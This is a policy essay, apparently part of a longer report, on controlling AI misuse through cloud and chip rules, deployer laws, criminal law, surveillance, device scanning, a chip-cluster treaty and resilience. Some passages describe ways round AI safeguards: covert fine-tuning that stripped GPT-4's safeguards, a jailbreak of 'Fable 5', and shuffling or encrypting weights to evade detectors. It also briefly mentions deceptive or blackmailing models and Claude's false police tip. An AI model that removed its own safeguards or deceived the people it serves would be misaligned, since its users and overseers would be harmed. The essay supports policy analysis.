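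These roles fit training better than misuse. A company training a frontier model may need tens of thousands of chips for months, and few customers rent that many. An intruder who downloads a model needs perhaps 24. A threshold low enough to include the intruder would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and the cloud company still couldn't see what the rented chips were doing without examining the customer's data. Record keeping would be more useful against misuse. If the police traced an attack to a rented server, the records could help them identify who paid for the server.

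Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access through an API. They receive every request in readable form, as Anthropic does, so a government could require them to use classifiers and suspend dangerous accounts. Webster notes that Moonshot AI and Alibaba have sought a share of such companies' revenue, which could give the developers a way to demand safeguards too. An attacker could avoid these hosts by renting machines and running a model on them, but that takes more skill and usually more money.

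American rules have developed slowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who train certain large models. It had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote use of restricted chips as well as the purchase of those chips. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

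A purely American requirement would not cover foreign cloud companies, including those in China. Egan and Heim therefore wanted other countries to adopt compatible rules. Without them, strict American checks would drive away some legitimate foreign customers as well as the few with something to hide.

### Tracking the chips

Chipmakers could help find out where their chips go. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for nearly 6,000 groups of 24 chips.

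The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and report any found in the wrong place. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one way to do this in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

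Knowing a chip's location helps catch smugglers, but it doesn't show which model the chip is running. A chip in an approved data centre in Ohio can run a downloaded model for a criminal or a university. A remote off switch would be more powerful, but Nvidia has strongly opposed building one because hackers could take it over. Foreign buyers would also worry that the US government might use it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China, but Nvidia said there were none.

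Tracking also gives other countries a reason to buy different chips. According to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and their production is limited. Those disadvantages matter a great deal to a company training frontier models, but much less to someone who only wants to run one.

None of these controls reaches the smaller models. TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights fit on a single gaming graphics card, so its users don't need a cloud account or a restricted chip.

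## What would regulating every company, user and computer take?

To reach someone who runs a downloaded model on a gaming computer, a government would have to regulate what companies and individuals do with AI, or what their computers can run. Either approach involves far more parties than the dozen or so frontier developers.

### Companies: what deployers must do

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed duties for deployers. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under *Article 26* of the Act, a company that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent staff oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the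 authorities. An employer must also inform its workers before using such a system in the workplace.

Companies don't have to do any of this yet. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because the EU gained time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

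Colorado plans to start sooner, on 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by x.AI could delay its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the duties. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider it. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the state attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before going to court.

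California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but cover fewer companies. They apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They also exempt most businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue, unless the business handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households or makes most of its money from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no size exemption and also covers nonprofits.

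The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would cost about 52,326 businesses a total of $3.5 billion in the first year and $1.0 billion a year after that. The first-year average is roughly $67,000 per business, but the rules on automated decisions account for only part of this. The agency later narrowed the rules and said this would cut the ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

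Colorado published no comparable estimate with its draft rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to this and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber represents businesses that would pay to comply, but its complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules may appear shortly before they take effect.

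Congress could still override state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to allow state laws on the use of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

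The best reason to regulate deployers is that they know more about their decisions than the model provider does. A bank assessing loan applicants is one example. An employer can also have a person reconsider a rejected job application.

These laws do very little about network break-ins, however. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about people and excludes technology used for cybersecurity. The AI Act's deployer duties don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to a marked-up copy of the amended Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A ransomware gang is unlikely to qualify for that exemption, but it also won't keep logs for inspectors.

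### Is it better to regulate uses than models?

Use-based regulation sets rules for what people do with AI, whoever they are. Supporters argue that it punishes those who cause harm and leaves developers free to experiment. The same model might help a student, a doctor and a fraudster, and only the fraudster has done wrong. Colorado's law follows this logic by exempting developers who build and use a system solely for research, as long as they don't use it to make consequential decisions about people.

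Dean Ball accepts part of this argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he expects the police and courts to remain the main defence against illegal uses of AI. But he objects that many laws described as use-based require companies to fill in paperwork before any harm occurs, on top of their existing legal duties, without defining what a responsible use would be.

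HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and all but small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that social media algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement. An employer might therefore have needed an impact assessment to post one, or even to have a chatbot help write it. They expect such rules to discourage some companies from using AI and to make others leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though new technologies usually spread better when ordinary employees can experiment.

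The objection is weaker against Colorado's law, which excludes advertising, routine scheduling and tools that only summarise or draft material for a person to review. The employer in this example would probably have no duties under it. Lawmakers can write a narrower use-based law, although companies can then dispute what each exclusion covers.

Ball's other objection is harder to answer. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police would have to investigate each one under a purely use-based system. The developer might have no duty to change the model that made the frauds possible, even though a single change could prevent thousands of them.

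Use-based rules also work poorly against dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. If training has made a model deceptive, its users usually can't tell, and they may be the people it deceives. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it makes little sense to put the legal duty on someone an AI system might blackmail. For such risks, they prefer entity-based regulation of the largest developers.

Punishing harmful uses works best when harms are frequent, limited and possible to put right. A court can make a bank reconsider a loan or repay a customer, and the penalty gives other banks a reason to be careful. Punishment works less well for a harm like an epidemic, because a court can't undo it and the first case might do so much damage that deterring later ones would matter little.

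### Companies that modify other companies' models

Some companies alter a model before they use or sell it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call them downstream developers in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* and estimate there are thousands. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models at the time, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

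Modifying a model can remove its safeguards. Customers can fine-tune some hosted models, which means training them further on their own examples. Researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's API to act on harmful instructions, and got past OpenAI's checks on the training examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Another team found that this sometimes happened even when the training data was ordinary and harmless.

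Other changes make a model more capable. A developer can teach it to use a web browser, have it choose the best of several answers, or write a program that coordinates several copies of it. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis by Davidson and others, which found that for most techniques, getting the same improvement in test results through more training would have taken more than 5 times the original compute. For many techniques, it would have taken more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

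A regulator could make downstream developers register, test their modified models and report incidents. But a start-up that can access a model only through an API may not know enough about it to test it properly. Williams and colleagues would therefore begin with the original developer. For example, it might have to watch for customers who fine-tune a model on data about weapons, and cut off their access. It might also have to limit fine-tuning to 10% of the compute used for the original training, or do extra checks above that. Williams and colleagues would regulate downstream developers directly only where those companies can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of real harm from modified models, so a cautious start was reasonable.

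Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the model's original training. This would cover a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but not one that only removes its safeguards, which takes far less compute. A better test would also depend on what the modification does.

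Duties on the original developer can reach the thousands of companies that modify models through an API, but not someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights.

### Individuals: the limits of punishment

Governments already regulate what individuals do with AI through criminal law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a computer, and developing a biological weapon can be punished with life in prison. These laws apply whatever tool the offender uses, so they cover crimes committed with a downloaded model as well as a hosted one. The best argument for relying on them is that the billions of people who commit no crime don't have to do anything to comply. Police and courts bear most of the cost of enforcing them.

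The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much better than the severity of the sentence. Hackers have little reason to expect to be caught. The think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that American authorities made an arrest in only about 3 of every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. Many of the other incidents involve attackers abroad, sometimes in countries that won't extradite them.

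Doubling the number of cybercrime investigators would probably be worthwhile, but it might raise the arrest rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Longer sentences would do even less about the 99.4% of cases that would still not lead to an arrest.

Some attackers don't fear punishment. The Tumbler Ridge attacker died by suicide after the shooting, and a hacker who works for a government has its protection. The police can arrest people for planning or attempting a crime, but only if they learn of the plan, and a person working alone with a downloaded model may never tell anyone.

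### Bostrom's freedom tags

If one person could kill millions, a government would have to prevent nearly every attempt. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examines what this would require. He observes that humanity was lucky nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

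His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- Governments can't monitor people closely enough to stop nearly all of them from doing something illegal.
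- No global authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Universal surveillance becomes relevant if one person or a small group could fairly easily cause devastation with a technology that nobody can keep out of reach. If one person in ten million would use it that way, that is 800 people in a population of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Even if education and better mental health care reduced the number of would-be attackers by 90%, 80 would remain, so those measures wouldn't be enough by themselves.

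Bostrom describes a system that might be enough, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around their neck. The tag would have cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police. People could take the tag off only where other sensors were watching them.

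He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He suggests that savings from reduced ordinary crime might cover this.

The $140 figure is an assumption about future prices, and the system could cost much more if it needed many officers. Even one false alarm per person a year would give the officers about 22 million recordings to review every day. They would also have to recognise what they saw. Someone cultivating a virus looks much like any other biologist, and a camera pointed at a laptop may show only a progress bar while a model runs for hours.

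Bostrom has serious reservations about his own example, and he chose its sinister name deliberately. He acknowledges that such a system could help a despot hold on to power. Even building one for emergencies would be risky, because a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any access, and showing officials only the information they need. He presents the danger of devastation as one reason for stronger surveillance, but says other reasons could outweigh it.

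The AI models available in 2026 don't clearly meet his condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into small companies' networks, which is serious but far from devastating. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus would come much closer to meeting it. But that person would still need DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, and a government can control those without putting a camera on everyone.

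### Computers: from the Clipper chip to phone scanning

The world has well over a billion personal computers and several billion smartphones. A rule for every computer would have to work on all of them, including those whose owners want to break the rule. Governments have tried something similar twice, first for encrypted phone calls and later for images of child abuse.

In April 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the police listen in. The government split each chip's unique key between two agencies, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data that the police would need to decrypt it. The chip at the other end would work only if that block passed a check.

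The check was too short. It had 16 bits, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could keep submitting random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. That is slow for a phone call but quick enough for email or stored files. The two users could then communicate with the government's own encryption while the police received useless data. They could also use other encryption software, which was free. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

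A longer check would have fixed the flaw Blaze found, but it wouldn't have stopped people from using other software. To prevent that, the government would have had to ban all other encryption.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would convert each photo into a short code that stayed the same after resizing or small edits, and compare it with a list of codes for known abuse images. Apple could examine the matches only after an account had about 30 of them. This is roughly the best case for scanning on people's own devices, because the target was specific and plainly illegal, and Apple would have learned nothing about most users' photos.

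Within weeks, programmers had extracted an early version of the matching software from Apple's operating system and made harmless-looking images to which it gave the same code as other pictures. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security experts explained the general problem in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). The people a phone scanner is supposed to catch can study it and keep altering an image until it no longer matches anything on the scanner's list. Other people can create innocent-looking files that do match, to get someone else into trouble. Publishing the list would help criminals, so users can't check what is on it, and a government could add political material without their knowledge.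 Scanning on the phone also gets around encryption, because the software reads a message before the phone encrypts it.

The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material. Services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, could have complied only by scanning on the user's device. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt messages encrypted this way. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position but kept voluntary scanning, and the two sides then began to negotiate a final law. If European governments could not agree on compulsory scanning for child abuse material, they would probably find it even harder to agree on scanning for AI models, which most people download for legitimate reasons.

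### Could a computer detect a forbidden model?

A government that banned a particular model might require every computer to scan its files for the model's weights. The simplest detector would compare each file's digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file, with the fingerprints of banned files. Changing a single weight slightly would produce a completely different fingerprint, so the detector would miss the file, and the model would still work just as well.

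A better detector would look for patterns in the weights, but the owner can rearrange those too. Part of a typical model calculates

y = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where x is a list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. If the owner shuffles the rows of W₁ and shuffles the columns of W₂ in the same way, y stays exactly the same. With 10,000 rows, the number of possible orders has more than 35,000 digits. A clever detector could search for features that survive shuffling, but the owner could also train the model a little further or compress it. Encrypting the file would hide everything until the model runs.

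A detector that instead watched what the computer does would have to read what the owner asks the model, so it would see everything a provider sees, but on the owner's private machine. Graphics card activity wouldn't be enough to identify a forbidden model, because games and video editing also use the card heavily, and a permitted model performs much the same calculations.

All of this assumes the detector is running. Someone who controls a computer can delete the detector, feed it false information or start a different operating system. A computer without an internet connection wouldn't report anything even if the detector worked. To prevent tampering, manufacturers would have to build machines that run only software with an approved digital signature, as games consoles do. Every programmer would then need permission to run their own code. People have repeatedly broken the locks on consoles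 and phones, and anyone who succeeds can publish the method for others with the same machine.

Locked machines would also take years to replace the computers people already own, and until then a criminal could buy a used gaming computer. Compulsory detection would mostly affect people who don't modify their computers, few of whom would be planning an attack. It could deter some casual misuse, but everyone else would lose a great deal of privacy and freedom.

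### A limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has proposed monitoring clusters of AI chips while leaving most personal computers alone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require a coalition led by the United States and China to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a facility that inspectors can monitor.

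At roughly $30,000 per chip, 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars. The limit would therefore cover many companies and universities but hardly any households. It is much lower than the thresholds that researchers have proposed for cloud customers.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². The two limits fit together. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching the ban would take them

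10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years.

Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, so training would take five years. Combining many small clusters over a network would break the rules, because the draft counts connected chips as one cluster.

More efficient training would undermine the limit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's run of 10²⁶ after about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient or help people avoid the monitoring. This is its most intrusive part because inspectors would have to monitor scientists' research as well as computers. The draft acknowledges that new methods could weaken the treaty and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

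The treaty would do much more to stop new models than to stop misuse of existing ones. Five B300 chips could hold a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic they are about as fast as 12 H100s. An attacker could therefore run such a model and stay below the treaty's limit, though not for many users at once.

Still, neither a provider nor a developer that publishes weights could keep improving a model for years under such a limit. If the United States and China enforced it, defenders might have time to catch up with the models that already exist. But it would also mean giving up more of the medical and scientific benefits of better models than any other option here would.

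### The options compared

The number of parties in the table is approximate, and the speeds assume that the necessary laws and equipment already exist.

| Approach | Parties | What the enforcer sees | What escapes | Privacy cost | Speed of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on frontier providers | About a dozen | Requests to hosted models and the answers | Downloaded models; projects divided among several providers | Moderate: software checks every conversation and staff read a few | Seconds to refuse a request; days to investigate a campaign |
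| Duties on companies that use AI | More than 50,000 under California's draft privacy rules alone | Companies' records of decisions and incidents | Criminals and private users | Low | Months or years |
| Criminal law for individuals | Everyone, though police investigate only suspects | Evidence from victims, informants and searches | Attackers who are unknown, abroad or willing to die | Low for most people | Usually after the harm |
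| Bostrom's universal surveillance | 8 billion people | Nearly everything people do and say | Activity that officers don't recognise; countries that refuse to take part | Extreme | Minutes, if an officer notices |
| Scanning every computer | Billions of devices | Files and programs on each device | Altered or encrypted models; machines whose owners remove the scanner | Very high | Seconds on machines that comply |
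| The draft treaty on chip clusters | Probably thousands of cluster owners | The location of chips and the work they do in monitored facilities | Existing models on small clusters and home computers | Low for most people, high for AI researchers | Slows new models over years; can't stop a single attack |

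## What are the dangers of relying on a few companies?

Controls on frontier providers are relatively easy to enforce because there are only about a dozen companies to supervise. But these companies keep the unrestricted models for themselves, decide who else may use them, and earn money from those decisions. If one of their controls fails, it can fail for millions of people at once. Some critics would therefore put more effort into making society harder to attack, whoever has the models.

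### Power and the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was an early critic. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer that must guarantee safety therefore can't release the model itself and can offer only a narrow service. The company's own staff keep the full version and can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better successor, so their advantage over everyone else grows. Howard fears that such groups could become more powerful than any state.

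Part of this has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Competing with them has also become more expensive than Howard expected. In 2023 he thought a rival could train a leading model for about $100 million, which most governments and large companies could afford. Anthropic spent nearly a hundred times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That covered much more than one training run, but few newcomers could spend nearly as much.

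Safety rules didn't cause most of this concentration. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it to the structure of the supply chain, the economics of developing AI and the industry's preference for ever larger models. All of these would still favour big companies if governments repealed every safety rule. Howard's argument is much stronger against rules that forbid some developers to compete, such as licences to train models or bans on publishing weights, than against duties to keep logs and refuse certain requests, which only add some cost. He warns that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

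Howard would regulate harmful uses instead, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasons that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. But developers use their own models, as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police showed, so rules about use would have to cover developers too.

Other proposals would limit how providers treat their customers. OpenAI, for example, sells its models to companies whose products compete with ChatGPT. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, describes such models as platforms and includes sample legislation. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes a rule forbidding providers to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality. Under such a rule, Anthropic couldn't make its own coding tool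 look better by slowing down its answers to a start-up.

A neutrality rule would need a safety exception, since a provider has to be able to refuse a dangerous customer. The provider could abuse that exception by declaring a competitor dangerous. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would make this harder. Neutrality rules would not cover the full model inside the company, which only inspectors could examine. Inspections also give the government more power, so the law should define what inspectors may demand and let a court review those demands.

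### Customers who lose access

People outside the United States have reason to worry about both the providers and the US government. In *Cut Off* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that each new frontier model will be released in stages. American security agencies will get it first, then trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that have passed strict checks. Others may have to use a restricted chatbot or coding tool. They will get unrestricted API access only when the next model has entered the first stage. Leicht also expects the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

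Besides security, he identifies limited computing capacity as a cause. Running a frontier model takes so many chips that serving one customer can mean turning away another. More efficient models won't necessarily solve this, because they make last year's capabilities cheap while the newest model still tends to cost more than its predecessor did. A company whose competitors or attackers have the newest model may need it too. Some customers would therefore miss out even if governments removed every security restriction.

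Independent researchers are in a similar position. RUSI notes that outside evaluators and laboratories have no shared definition of adequate access, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. This lack of clarity is a problem for the controls, because outsiders find many of their flaws. Amazon's researchers, for instance, found the jailbreak in Fable 5. If a provider admits only a few trusted partners, fewer people will look for such flaws.

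Customers who lose access may also turn to models that no provider controls. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A British group that includes the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans its own frontier model. Some of this would happen anyway because of price and national pride. But if a restriction leads thousands of honest foreign companies to switch to downloadable models, the provider loses these customers and those models become more popular. The restriction also doesn't stop criminals from downloading the same models.

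Anthropic and OpenAI admitted more organisations to their restricted programmes in 2026, but they can reverse these decisions. RUSI would prefer shared, published standards that say who gets which kind of access, for how long and on what grounds. It argues that companies with a common standard could also resist government pressure better than companies negotiating alone.

Leicht proposes that American allies bargain for access to frontier models. A country could offer cheap electricity to an American data centre in return for a contractual guarantee of access. The company would lose the electricity if it broke the guarantee. If Washington ordered it to do so, the company would lobby against the order to protect its large investment. This might work in a slow trade dispute, but it would have done little on 12 June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

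Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should pay for safer open-weight models, because other countries will otherwise depend on Chinese ones. The government would set standards for performance and safety and promise tens of billions of dollars to developers that met them, paying only on delivery. Users abroad would have American models that nobody could take away. The plan depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove, which developers don't yet know how to build reliably. Without such safeguards, the government might pay to spread the same hacking capabilities it had asked providers to withhold.

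### When one control fails

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many parties can obtain powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that such policies create single points of failure. If thousands of products run on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping models scarce is also badly prepared if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that some safety work requires.

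One jailbreak and one government letter were enough to shut down Fable 5 in June. The shutdown would have done much more damage if the government had licensed only one provider, because customers could not have switched to another company.

Central control also lets a provider address a flaw for all its users at once. Once Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, it could apply it to every conversation with Fable 5. Nobody can do this for every copy of a downloaded model. Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, according to RUSI, so a flaw in a popular Qwen model could remain in many thousands of copies until their owners replaced them. Having several good models from independent developers does more to prevent a monoculture than publishing weights, because everyone could still download the same model.

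Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), compares AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download one. They have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

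That history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down leading shopping and search sites before defences improved. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. According to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, defenders may respond slowly partly because they have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, so organisations that can't risk a failure hesitate to use them. An attacker can use an unreliable tool and try again if it fails.

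Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They consider a catastrophe from such an AI speculative and, for now, cautiously recommend measures like encouraging open models. Someone who expects such a catastrophe within a few years could agree with everything they say about hacking and still want only a few closely supervised developers.

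### What providers gain and lose

A provider also has financial reasons to be less careful than the public would like. Dean Ball, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after a broad release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion in its first 20 weeks. If a week's delay removed one of those weeks, it would cost the developer $250 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million. On these numbers, a company would save money by breaking the law to avoid even an hour's delay, although it might lose far more if its model then helped cause a disaster.

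Refusing a customer also costs a provider money. The loss is smaller when chips are scarce, as Leicht describes, because the provider can sell the same capacity to someone else. A provider with spare chips loses the whole sale, so a regulator should watch providers most closely when they are competing hard for customers.

Providers can also profit from regulation if it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. Howard noted that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with links to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. RUSI adds that a company that gives officials early access may gain an advantage in winning government contracts. These interests are a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but they don't make it wrong, and some proposals may not favour the company making them. Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold, for example, would probably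 affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Critics quoted by NPR similarly think that a slowdown among the largest AI companies could strengthen those companies just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). This depends on who has to slow down. Smaller developers can close the gap if only the leaders pause, but if everyone has to stop, the leaders keep their advantage and can go on selling the best models.

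The same commercial pressures are an argument for binding rules, because a provider that refuses risky customers is less likely to lose business to domestic competitors if they have to refuse those customers too.

### Stopping an attack later

Provider controls are meant to keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of measures society can take once those people have it. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards.

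Some defenses against ransomware don't depend on which AI model the criminal used. Police in different countries could cooperate so that a criminal who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has more reason to fear arrest. The hospital could fix its software, require a second proof of identity at login, and divide its network so that an intruder in the billing office can't reach the intensive care unit. It could also keep backups offline so that it can restore its records without paying.

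They work well together with provider controls because

expected damage = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success.

If providers halved the number of attacks, better software halved their chance of success, and backups halved the damage from each successful attack, the expected damage would fall to one eighth. Even without the providers' help, a hospital could cut it to a quarter with better software and backups.

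This calculation is less reassuring when a single success would be a disaster. Suppose 100 people independently try to start an epidemic and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving each person's chance reduces this to 39%, and halving the number of attempts as well reduces it to 22%. Both measures are worth having, but a 22% chance is still far too high.

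| Danger | What resilience can do | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browsers, phones and other software that updates itself | Makers find flaws and send repairs to millions of devices | Attackers can study a repair before everyone has installed it |
| Attacks on hospitals, power grids and old equipment | Divided networks, offline backups and spare systems limit the damage | Many operators lack money and staff, and replacing equipment takes years |
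| Biological weapons | DNA screening, control of materials, disease monitoring, and stocks of medicine and masks | A disease can spread before anyone develops a vaccine |
| AI systems that their developers can't control | Human approval for important decisions, and plans for working without AI | Nobody has experience with such systems, and they might get around the defences |

Some of the best places to intervene are in biology, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get past the controls and report what they find. Howard would secure DNA printers if they turned out to be dangerous. He writes that this would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

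These physical controls can fail, as they did when suppliers shipped disguised influenza fragments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A provider's refusal to help design a pathogen is therefore still useful even if every supplier screens its orders.

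The report also describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Some cybersecurity procedures are fairly mature, but there is little evidence about how well most measures work against AI-enabled harms. Society can also be slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood its dangers.

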